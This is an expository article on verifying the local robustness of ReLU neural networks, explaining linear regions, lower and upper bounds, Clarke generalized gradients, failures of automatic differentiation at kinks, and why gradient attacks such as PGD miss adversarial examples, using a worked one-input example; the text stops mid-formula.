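# Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks: what gradients can and cannot show

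## What does it mean to verify that a ReLU network is robust?

Verifying a neural network means proving or refuting a statement about every output the trained network can produce on a given set of inputs. One widely studied property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input, such as a photograph, do not change how the network classifies it. A slightly altered input that does change the classification is called an adversarial example. Running the network on many altered inputs may reveal one, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the set of possible alterations is effectively infinite.

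Much of the literature studies networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) calls the most commonly used activation function. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph has a corner at z = 0, where the function has no derivative. A common claim is that these corners make ReLU networks hard to verify.

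### The network and its pieces

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the activation function to every entry. With two hidden layers the whole network is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

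The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Each ReLU is one neuron, and its input is called its pre-activation.

Affine maps are continuous and so is max(0, z), so f is continuous as well. It is also piecewise linear, and some bookkeeping from Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, makes this plain. For a given input, record for each neuron whether it is on (positive pre-activation) or off. The resulting list is the activation pattern. Now write each layer's part of the list along the diagonal of a matrix D, with 1 for on and 0 for off. As long as the pattern stays the same, multiplying by D has the same effect as applying the ReLUs, and

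f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, meaning that the same ReLUs are active for all of them. On each linear region, the network is a single affine function, a fixed matrix times the input x plus a constant.

Regions meet at kinks, where the pre-activation of some neuron is exactly zero. The network's slope may change abruptly at a kink, but its value does not jump. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the kinks form a flat hyperplane (a straight line, if the network has two inputs). Deeper neurons have what Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call bent hyperplanes, which are flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where they meet an earlier layer's kinks. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that every region with a fixed activation pattern is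 convex. Minimising the network over one region is therefore easy, because the network is affine there and the region is a convex set with flat sides.

The slope does not always change at a kink, because kinks can cancel. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two neurons with a kink at zero, yet it equals x everywhere. For this reason, papers define "linear region" differently, and Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in use. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six neurons, has seven regions if one counts activation patterns and three if one counts the different affine functions it computes. Counting activation patterns suits verification because a verifier works with the neurons it is given and would need extra computation to find which kinks cancel.

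### Robustness as a minimum

A robustness claim needs a perturbation set, the altered inputs that the claim covers. The usual choice is a box of radius ε around one input x₀, where every coordinate may move by at most ε in either direction. The set can be narrower; for instance, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lets only a chosen subset of the input features vary.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The prediction survives against that rival while the margin stays positive. With many classes there are many margins, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) handles them by adding one affine layer to the network that computes all the differences. A further step reduces them to a single number, the smallest, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The margin m(x) is thus itself the output of a ReLU network, with all the properties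 just described, and local robustness becomes a question about an optimisation problem:

minimise m(x) over all x in the perturbation set

If the minimum is positive, the network is robust on that set. If it is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. This counts a tie as a failure, as Li, Song and Li (2026) do in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. The same form covers much more than robustness. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) show how to turn any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities on the outputs into extra layers whose single output has to stay positive. They also point out that verification needs only the sign of the minimum. Its exact value measures the margin by which the property holds.

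### A network with one input

A network small enough to check by hand makes the definitions concrete. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, which is a box of radius 1 around x₀ = 0. It has one hidden layer of three neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

and its margin is

m(x) = c − 1 + h₁ − 4h₂ + 6h₃

We can read c − 1 + h₁ + 6h₃ as the score of the correct class and 4h₂ as the score of the only other class. Changing the bias c moves the whole graph up or down. Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but only three occur for x between −1 and 1, ignoring the endpoint x = −1, where the pre-activation of h₁ is zero.

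| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Margin | Slope | Margin at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | on, off, off | c + x | 1 | c − 1 and c |
| 0 to 0.5 | on, on, off | c − 3x | −3 | c and c − 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | on, on, on | c − 3 + 3x | 3 | c − 1.5 and c |

The margin rises from c − 1 to c at x = 0, falls to c − 1.5 at x = 0.5, and rises back to c. It is linear between these points, so its minimum must be at one of them. The minimum is c − 1.5, at x = 0.5.

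With c = 1.2, the minimum is −0.3, so the network is not robust, and every x from 0.4 to 0.6 is a counterexample. With c = 1.7, the minimum is 0.2, so the network is robust.

Whether the network is robust also depends on the radius. For c = 1.2, the counterexample nearest to x₀ = 0 is at distance 0.4, so the same network is robust on any box around x₀ with radius below 0.4. Some methods search for this distance instead of fixing ε in advance.

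Checking the ends of every piece works here because there are only three pieces, but the number grows quickly with more neurons. According to a formula that Hanin and Rolnick quote, a single hidden layer of k neurons in general position divides the input space into 2ᵏ regions if the network has at least k inputs. For 784-pixel images, such a layer with 500 neurons creates 2⁵⁰⁰ regions. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general.

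### Searching and proving

Suppose someone tests the network with c = 1.2 at four evenly spaced inputs, −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The margins are 0.2, about 0.87, 0.2 and 1.2, which are all positive, but the network is not robust.

The four evaluations show that the minimum margin is at most 0.2. Any evaluation of the margin inside the perturbation set gives an upper bound on the minimum, and a search that moves towards low values instead of following a grid gives a tighter one. A bound of zero or less proves that the network is not robust, but a positive bound doesn't show whether it is. An observed low of 0.2 is consistent with both the fragile network above, whose true minimum is −0.3, and the robust one with c = 1.7, whose true minimum is 0.2.

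A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius at which the network is safe. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at radius ε does not guarantee safety at that radius.

Proving robustness requires a lower bound, a number L with L ≤ m(x) for every x in the perturbation set, including untested ones. If L is positive, the network is robust. L does not have to equal the minimum. For c = 1.7, a lower bound of 0.05 would be enough. A lower bound of −1 would also be correct for that network, but it would not show whether the network is robust.

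Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no single run can confirm a lower bound, whose validity depends on the argument behind it. The rules of the annual verification competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation, since it can produce the offending input.

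*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows how far apart the two bounds can be in practice. It tests a small convolutional network, trained to be robust, that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε = 0.4. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the perturbation set, found counterexamples for 39.22% of the test images. An earlier certification method had proved robustness for enough images to show that at most 62.49% had counterexamples. The paper's exact method decided every image and found that 48.98% had one. Both bounds were correct, but PGD had missed counterexamples for almost one image in ten, and more than one in eight images were robust without the earlier method being able to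 prove it. The network is tiny by present standards and ε = 0.4 is a very large perturbation, which probably widens both gaps.

### Sound and complete

A verifier can report that the property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

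A verifier that computes a valid but loose lower bound is sound and incomplete. On the network with c = 1.7, it might compute a bound of −1 and return "unknown", although the property is true. Checking both ends of every linear piece, as above, is sound and complete. A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every question only if given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that with a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some questions open. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it will answer more of them if given more time.

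Whether an attack counts as sound depends on the definition. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false, which is all an attack can do. Under the definition used here, an attack that answers only "fails" or "unknown" is trivially sound, because it never claims to have proved a property. It becomes unsound if its user takes the failure to find a counterexample as proof that the property holds.

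Under the competition's 2026 rules, set out by Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points whether the property holds or not, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses "holds" whenever its attack fails would need more than fifteen correct answers for each wrong one to score above zero.

### Which kinks matter

Most neurons in a trained network never switch between on and off within a small box of inputs. To find out which ones might, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over the whole perturbation set. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns its input unchanged throughout the set, so the verifier can replace it with the identity. If u is at most zero, the neuron outputs zero throughout the set. If l is below zero and u is above zero, the neuron is called unstable, because the bounds allow it to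 be on or off.

In the example, the pre-activation of h₁ is x + 1, which runs from 0 to 2, so h₁ is stable. The pre-activation of h₂ runs from −1 to 1 and that of h₃ from −1.5 to 0.5, so both are unstable. These bounds are exact. In deeper layers a verifier usually has to use looser bounds, which can be correct and still force it to treat a stable unit as unstable. For example, if its bounds on x + 1 were −0.5 and 2.5, it would have to treat h₁ as unstable too.

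Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable neurons at ε = 0.1 in two digit classifiers with the same architecture, which has 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained to minimise a certified bound on the worst-case loss and averaged about 121 unstable neurons per image. The other was trained on PGD examples and averaged about 546. The number of unstable neurons therefore depends on the weights and the box, and the size of the network sets only an upper limit.

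When no neuron is unstable, the network is a single affine function on the entire box. The minimum margin is then the margin at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so a gradient computed at one point is enough to prove a bound for every point in the box. In the example, the box from −0.6 to −0.4 has centre −0.5 and ε = 0.1. The margin at the centre is c − 0.5 and the slope is 1, so the minimum is c − 0.6.

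"Gradient-based analysis" covers both attacks that follow the gradient towards lower margins and certificates based on its size. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents one such certificate, by Hein and Andriushchenko, as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Unstable neurons complicate both uses. On the full interval from −1 to 1, the gradient at x = −0.5 is still 1, which gives no indication that the slope changes to −3 beyond x = 0. At x = 0, the input whose robustness is in question, the margin has no ordinary gradient, only a range of slopes called the generalized gradient.

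## What is the gradient of a ReLU network at a kink?

A single ReLU has no derivative at zero because its left derivative there is 0 and its right derivative is 1. Since ReLU is convex, convex analysis offers a substitute called a subgradient. A subgradient at zero is the slope of a line that passes through the origin and never rises above ReLU's graph. The set of all such slopes is the interval [0, 1], called the subdifferential of ReLU at zero.

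Each subgradient of a convex function gives a line that bounds the function from below everywhere, which is useful to a verifier. But a network's margin is generally not convex. In the running example, h₂ enters the margin with weight −4, which turns its corner upside down and gives the margin's graph a peak at x = 0. No line through the peak stays below the graph on both sides. The margin therefore needs a different definition of subgradient, one that doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

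### Clarke's generalized gradient

The usual replacement for the gradient comes from the mathematician Frank Clarke. It applies to any locally Lipschitz function, which means that near each point the output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input. All ReLU networks have this property. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length (or, with more inputs, no area or volume), and a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution lands in it with probability zero.

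Clarke's definition approaches the problem point through points where the gradient exists, collects the limits of those gradients, and fills in everything between them:

∂f(x) = conv { lim ∇f(xᵢ) : xᵢ → x, with f differentiable at each xᵢ }

Here conv stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the generalized gradient of a piecewise linear function at x is the convex hull of the gradients of the pieces that meet there. In the running example, pieces with slopes 1 and −3 meet at x = 0, so the generalized gradient there is the interval [−3, 1]. At x = 0.5 it is [−3, 3]. Inside a piece it contains only that piece's slope.

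A network with several outputs has a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, instead of a gradient. The same definition gives the generalized Jacobian. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) describes it informally as the convex hull of the Jacobians at nearby differentiable points. In the running example, the correct class's score, c − 1 + h₁ + 6h₃, has slope 1 on both sides of x = 0. The rival's score, 4h₂, has slope 0 on the left and 4 on the right. The generalized Jacobian at x = 0 is therefore the set of pairs (1, t) with t between 0 and 4, and subtracting the second entry from the first gives the interval [−3, 1] again.

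For smooth functions, a zero derivative is the standard sign of a possible minimum. The nonsmooth version is Fermat's rule, which *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) states for all locally Lipschitz functions: at a local minimum, the generalized gradient contains 0. In the example, the margin is lowest at x = 0.5, where the generalized gradient [−3, 3] contains 0. But the generalized gradient at x = 0 is [−3, 1], which also contains 0, and that point is a local maximum. A point that is "stationary" in this sense therefore need not be a minimum. The paper's convergence theorem for gradient descent on such functions guarantees only that, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the search stays within bounds, every point where it settles is stationary in this sense.

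Smooth functions also have zero derivatives at their peaks, so kinks do not cause that ambiguity. But kinks do remove a useful signal. The gradient shrinks near a smooth minimum, which can indicate that a search is close. In the example, the slope is −3 just to the left of x = 0.5 and 3 just to the right, however close one gets. For this reason, Bareilles and colleagues reject the argument that a method can treat the function as smooth if it never lands exactly on a kink. In their illustration, gradient descent zigzags across the kink that contains the minimum. BFGS, a standard method that converges very quickly on smooth functions, also oscillates and loses its speed advantage.

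### Where the chain rule fails

Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation rather than by computing Clarke's set. It splits the network into elementary operations and multiplies their derivatives using the chain rule. When the input to a ReLU is exactly zero, the software has to insert some number for the missing derivative. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) write this number as s = ReLU′(0) and note that the libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and Jax all set it to 0.

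At x = 0 in the running example, only h₂ has a pre-activation of zero, and the chain rule gives a slope of 1 − 4s. The libraries' convention, s = 0, gives 1, the slope on the left. Setting s = 1 gives −3, the slope on the right, and values of s between 0 and 1 give the rest of [−3, 1]. All of these slopes belong to the generalized gradient, but someone looking for a lower margin would step left from x₀ = 0 with s = 0 and right with s = 1.

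The answer can also fall outside the generalized gradient altogether. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The two kinks cancel, so the function is the identity. Its slope is 1 everywhere, and its generalized gradient at 0 therefore contains only 1. PyTorch uses 0 for both undefined derivatives and returns a gradient of 2.

The error arises because the software treats the two neurons separately, although their slopes are linked. To the left of zero, ReLU(x) has slope 0 and ReLU(−x) has slope −1, which gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. To the right, the slopes are 1 and 0, which gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. At zero, the software uses 0 for both, as if both neurons were off, which gives 2. No other input turns both neurons off, so this is not the slope of any linear region of the network.

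Bareilles and colleagues add an example that does have a kink. The function ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope ½ to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its generalized gradient at zero is [½, 1]. Automatic differentiation returns 0 there. If this function were a margin, an attack that stops when the computed gradient is zero would stop at x = 0, even though moving left would steadily reduce the margin.

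### General position

In both failures, two neurons have their kinks at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis state a condition that rules this out. They call the set of a neuron's kinks its kernel. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every group of k neurons, the points that lie in all k kernels form a finite union of polytopes (flat-sided bodies) of dimension d − k. With two inputs, each kernel must consist of straight segments, two kernels may cross only at isolated points, and three may not meet at all. With one input, each kernel is a set of isolated points, and no two neurons may share a point. The running example, with kinks at −1, 0 and 0.5, satisfies the condition, but the identity example violates it.

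They prove that for a network in general position, the generalized Jacobian at any input is exactly the set of results the chain rule can give when each missing derivative is replaced by some number between 0 and 1. Libraries use 0, so for such a network their result is always an element of the generalized Jacobian. The intuition is that kinks which cross properly divide the neighbourhood of the crossing point into regions with every combination of units on and off, so whichever combination the software picks, some region next to the point has it.

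Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the networks not in general position have measure zero in the space of weights. A small change to the identity example, replacing ReLU(−x) with ReLU(−x − 0.01), is enough to take it out of this set. The kinks now lie at −0.01 and 0, and between them both neurons are off, so the function has a new short interval where its slope is 2. The software still returns 2 at x = 0, but this is now a valid answer because the generalized gradient there is [1, 2].

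"Almost every network" means almost every choice of weights from a continuous distribution. This describes random initialisation well and plausibly describes trained weights, but it may not describe weights set by hand. For example, the extra ReLUs that compute the smallest of several margins have weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, so the theorem does not automatically cover a network that includes them.

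Jordan and Dimakis needed the result because the largest element of the generalized Jacobian determines the Lipschitz constant. The false slope of 2 would have doubled the constant computed for the identity function. Someone who only wants an upper bound can tolerate this error, since Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) prove in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* that the largest value the chain rule can give is still a valid bound.

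### The "measure zero" argument

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to each of three claims that people tend to take for granted when they defend automatic differentiation by arguing that kinks have measure zero and so cannot matter.

The composition of two continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere may not itself be differentiable almost everywhere. A counterexample uses the Cantor set, which has measure zero although it contains uncountably many points. An inner function f maps a set of length ½ in the interval from 0 to 1 into the Cantor set, and an outer function g has no derivative at the points of the Cantor set. The composition then has no derivative on the set of length ½.

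The chain rule can fail at every point even when both functions and their composition are differentiable almost everywhere. For example, let f(x) = ½ for every x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − ½) + ½. The composition g(f(x)) is constant, so its derivative is 0. But for every x, the chain rule requires the derivative of g at ½, which does not exist.

Libraries fill in a chosen number where a derivative is undefined, but Lee and colleagues show that the chain rule can still give the wrong answer. They construct functions f and g for which f has derivative 0 on a set of positive length, while the composition g(f(x)) has derivative 2 there. The chain rule multiplies the number chosen for the derivative of g by 0, so the result is 0 whatever number is chosen.

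Unlike the Cantor constructions, the ReLU counterexample resembles what neural networks compute. Suppose that every neuron in one layer is off throughout some region of inputs. A neuron in the next layer with a bias of zero then has a pre-activation of exactly zero throughout the region, so the inputs that put it at its kink form a set of positive volume. The computed gradient is still correct inside the region, because the chain rule multiplies the number inserted for the derivative at the kink by a derivative of 0. Bareilles and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels in which random inputs to ReLU networks with random weights hit a kink with positive probability. Layers in which every neuron is off could explain some of those hits.

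### What automatic differentiation computes

Neural networks avoid the worst counterexamples because their component functions are well behaved. Two theories from 2020 use this property to prove that automatic differentiation is correct almost everywhere.

Bolte and Pauwels introduced conservative fields, which assign a set of candidate gradients to each input. As the input moves along any reasonably regular path, the output's rate of change must, at almost every moment, equal the product of the velocity and every candidate gradient at that input. For the identity example, the field that assigns {1} to every non-zero input and the interval [0, 2] to zero meets this condition. A path that crosses zero is there only for an instant, and a path that rests at zero has velocity 0, so even the false slope of 2 gives the correct rate of change at almost every moment.

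According to a summary by Bareilles and colleagues, a conservative field of a function such as a ReLU network equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. If its sets are convex, they contain Clarke's generalized gradient. The theory also gives convergence guarantees for training with the gradients that PyTorch and TensorFlow compute. Bertoin and colleagues point out that, as a consequence, any fixed number used for ReLU′(0), even one outside the range 0 to 1, gives the true gradient for almost all weights.

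Lee and colleagues start from the program that computes the function. They consider functions that are "piecewise analytic under analytic partition", which means that one can divide the input space along the zero sets of analytic functions (functions that equal their Taylor series) and use one analytic formula on each piece. The intensional derivative at an input is the derivative of the formula used there, even if the piece is a single point. If a program computes ReLU as 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x > 0, the intensional derivative at zero is 0, which is the libraries' convention. A program could also compute ReLU as 0 for x < 0, 2x at x = 0, and x for x > 0, and the intensional derivative at zero would then be 2.

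This explains the software's answer in the identity example. At x = 0 both ReLUs use the formula 0, so the program evaluates 2x − 0 + 0, which has slope 2. Lee and colleagues prove that intensional derivatives exist at every input, obey a chain rule, and agree with the ordinary derivative at almost all inputs. They also show that most automatic differentiation systems compute intensional derivatives.

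These theorems justify the computed gradient at a typical input, but they do not guarantee a sensible answer at a particular kink. A verification problem may well be centred on a kink, as the running example is.

### Kinks in finite precision

Measure-zero arguments apply to real numbers, but a computer has only finitely many numbers, and rounding can turn a very small pre-activation into an exact zero. Bertoin and colleagues tested whether this matters by training two fully connected networks on MNIST in PyTorch's default 32-bit precision, with the same initial weights and batches. The runs differed only in the value of ReLU′(0), which was 0 in one and 1 in the other. In exact arithmetic, the two runs would stay identical with probability 1.

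The two runs had identical weights for 64 iterations, then separated abruptly at iteration 65. Repeating the run with ReLU′(0) = 0 reproduced the original exactly, which rules out other sources of randomness. Accumulated rounding errors don't explain the separation either, because they would have made the runs drift apart gradually from the start. The cause was a neuron in the first hidden layer whose pre-activation was exactly zero at iteration 65. The smallest pre-activations in a batch were typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, close to the limit of 32-bit precision. The separation disappeared in 64-bit precision.

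Bertoin and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran the whole MNIST dataset through each. The table gives the share of weight sets for which choosing 0 instead of 1 changed the output of backpropagation (the usual form of automatic differentiation in deep learning) for at least one image.

| Precision | Weight sets affected |
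|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% |
| 64 bits | 0% |

The 40% figure is the share of weight sets for which at least one image in the dataset was affected, not the share of gradients affected. Affected batches were rare, but the gradient changed greatly in them. In full training runs at 32 bits, test accuracy fell as ReLU′(0) moved away from 0, so the libraries' convention appears to be good for training.

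These experiments all measured gradients with respect to the weights, whereas verification holds the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the input. An exact zero can affect both gradients, because both are computed backwards through the same ReLUs, but Bertoin and colleagues did not measure how often it affects the input gradient. Their results suggest that this is rare at 32 bits. If affected images occurred independently, a 40% chance of finding at least one among MNIST's 60,000 training images would correspond to about one image in 120,000.

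Finite precision also weakens the theorems, because the numbers a computer can represent have measure zero among the reals. A result that holds almost everywhere could therefore fail at every one of them. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) construct a program that computes a straight line, but automatic differentiation returns the wrong slope at every representable input. The programmer can choose what that wrong slope is.

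They also prove that in an ordinary network where every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative with respect to the weights wherever that derivative exists. Elsewhere it returns an element of the generalized gradient if the inserted number is 0 or 1. For a given input, the derivative fails to exist at no more than a fraction n/|M| of the representable weight settings, where n is the number of ReLUs and |M| is the number of representable numbers. For the 768 ReLUs in the network that Bertoin and colleagues sampled, this bound is below 2 in 10 million at 32 bits and about 1.2% at 16 bits.

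The experiment found far higher shares, but this does not contradict the bound. The bound is for a single input, while the experiment used a whole dataset for each set of weights. The bound also counts all representable settings equally, including enormous ones, and assumes exact arithmetic. Bertoin and colleagues drew small weights, as is usual at the start of training, and their hardware rounded every intermediate result.

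Even when every neuron has a bias, the software can return the wrong gradient with respect to the input. If both neurons in the identity example have a bias of 0, it still returns 2 as the slope in x. For verification, the condition to check is therefore still general position.

In *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, Boustany (2024) separates errors caused by kinks from those caused by rounding alone. He studied max-pooling, which image classifiers use to keep the largest of a group of numbers, and which has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest. He wrote two programs for the maximum that differ only in how they divide the derivative among tied numbers, and subtracted one from the other. The result is always 0, so its derivative should be 0 too, but at one tie automatic differentiation returned −1.5. In another test, with four equal numbers, the correct derivative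 was 0 whichever rule one used, and the software returned about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In networks with max-pooling, he found that the large errors could arise throughout the weight space in 16-bit arithmetic, but only the tiny ones remained in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can distort computed gradients far more in a network designed to exploit it. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove that a floating-point network can have almost any outputs together with almost any computed gradients with respect to its input. Their construction places two networks side by side. One produces the desired outputs, and its small weights shrink the gradient until it rounds to zero. The other outputs zero for every input but produces the desired gradient. Seven layers are enough at 16 bits of precision or more.

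The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and GELU, which have no kinks, so the effect comes from floating-point arithmetic in general. The construction needs separate neurons to detect each representable input, so the network is far too large to build in practice and very unlikely to arise through training. Still, it shows that a fragile classifier can have a computed gradient of zero everywhere. Park and colleagues mention protection against gradient-based attacks as a possible use.

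### Repairing the gradient

For an ordinary network, a missing gradient is easy to detect because the forward pass already computes every pre-activation. If none of them is zero, the network is differentiable at that input, and automatic differentiation returns its gradient, up to rounding. If one is zero, a tiny random change to the input will almost always move it into the interior of a linear region, where the gradient exists. Higher precision makes accidental zeros even rarer.

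Some algorithms compute an element of Clarke's set directly. According to Lee, Park and Aiken, a randomised algorithm by Kakade and Lee does so in time proportional to that needed to evaluate the function. Deterministic algorithms by Khan and Barton are slower, by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation* (2024) adapts automatic differentiation to functions whose kinks all come from absolute values. Training problems for ReLU networks are of this kind, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|).

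The undefined gradient is therefore a defect that can usually be repaired, except in networks with hand-set weights, calculations in very low precision, and networks built to deceive. Even a correct gradient gives only the local slope, so it can mislead, as it does at x = −0.5 in the running example. *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (2026) describes a similar failure in training. As long as no pre-activation is zero at any step, automatic differentiation gives the exact derivative of a training run with respect to its starting point. In one example, where a ReLU switches on at step 72, using that derivative to choose between two nearby starting points still selects the worse one.

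## Why does following the gradient miss adversarial examples?

An attack has to find only one counterexample. The gradient of the margin shows which way the margin rises near the current input, so stepping the opposite way should lead towards one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η sign(∇m(xₜ)))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0, so every coordinate with a non-zero slope moves by the step size η. Π then maps the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set, which for a box means clipping each coordinate to its limits. Some versions step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attack succeeds if it reaches an input where the margin is zero or negative.

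### PGD on the running example

Suppose c = 1.2 and PGD starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The libraries set ReLU′(0) = 0, so the computed slope at the start is 1 and PGD steps left. The slope stays at 1 until PGD reaches x = −1 after ten steps, where the margin is 0.2. At that point the pre-activation of h₁ is exactly zero, so the software computes a slope of 0 and PGD stops without finding a counterexample.

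With ReLU′(0) = 1, the computed slope at the start is −3, so PGD steps right. Its fourth step reaches x = 0.4, where the margin is 0, and its fifth reaches x = 0.5, where the margin is −0.3. Whether the attack succeeds here depends on the value the software uses for ReLU′(0).

Starting from a random point removes this dependence, because a random point almost never lies on a kink. But half of all uniformly random starts still fail. From every start below 0, PGD moves left and ends at x = −1. From every start above 0, it finds a counterexample if its steps are small. The kink at x = 0 causes none of these failures, since the slope is also 1 at x = −0.01, where it is well defined.

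### Local minima

The point x = −1 is a local minimum of the margin over the box, and smooth functions can have local minima too. Any smooth function that stays within 0.1 of the example's margin is at most 0.3 at x = −1, at least 1.1 at x = 0 and at most −0.2 at x = 0.5. An attack on such a function that starts near −1 and takes small downhill steps cannot cross the hill between −1 and 0.5.

The usual remedy is to restart from many random points. On the running example, the chance that ten restarts all fail is 1 in 1,024. Restarting works this well only because the network has one input.

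A network with d inputs can contain d copies of the example. Let g(x) be the example's margin with c = 0, which falls from 0 at x = 0 to −1 at the left end and to −1.5 at x = 0.5. Define the margin of the larger network as

M(x) = 1.5d − 0.3 + g(x₁) + … + g(x_d)

For d = 1 this is the running example. For any d, the minimum margin is −0.3, reached when every coordinate is 0.5. If PGD leaves even one coordinate at −1, the margin is at least 0.2. PGD moves each coordinate by that coordinate's own slope, so it succeeds only if every coordinate starts above 0, which has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance for a random start. With 1,000 restarts, the chance of success is about 62% for 10 inputs and about 1 in 34,000 for 25 inputs. The steps also have to be smaller as d grows, because the errors in all the coordinates add up (a step of 0.1/d is small enough). Someone who knew how the network was built could minimise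 each g separately and find the counterexample at once.

### Flat regions and sudden changes of slope

Below x = −1, all three neurons of the running example are off and the margin stays at 0.2. If the box had radius 1.5 and PGD started at x = −1.2, the gradient would be exactly zero and PGD would never move. Such flat regions are characteristic of ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh also level off, but their slopes never reach zero in exact arithmetic, though rounding can turn a tiny slope into zero. As long as the slope is nonzero, a sign step has the same length however small the slope is.

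Even when the gradient points in the right direction, it can be a poor guide to how far to go. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes a single step as long as the radius of the box. From x = 0 in the running example, it lands at −1 or 1, depending on the value used for ReLU′(0), and the margin is positive at both points. Extrapolating from x = 0 with slope −3 gives a margin of −1.8 at x = 1, but the true margin there is 1.2 because the slope changes to 3 at x = 0.5.

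PGD's smaller steps reduce this problem, but a fixed step can still be too long. Starting at x = 0 with ReLU′(0) = 1 and a step size of 0.35, PGD moves to 0.35, then alternates forever between 0.7 and 0.35, where the margins are 0.3 and 0.15. It keeps jumping over the counterexamples between 0.4 and 0.6. Steps of 0.2 or less cannot jump over them.

An attack can also overshoot on a smooth function, but there the second derivative gives some indication of how quickly the slope is changing. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero however close the next kink is.

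### Masked gradients

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the counterexamples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before passing it to the running example. The margin becomes a step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. PGD cannot move from its random starting point, so it succeeds only if that point is already a counterexample.

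The defended network is more fragile than the original. Rounding turns every input between 0.25 and 0.75 into 0.5, where the margin is −0.3, so counterexamples now fill a quarter of the interval instead of a tenth. Yet PGD now succeeds from a quarter of random starts, down from half. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute slopes on the original network and test the resulting inputs on the defended one.

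The loss function can also hide the gradient. Many attacks try to raise the training loss instead of lowering the margin. For two classes the usual loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope is

−m′(x) / (1 + eᵐ)

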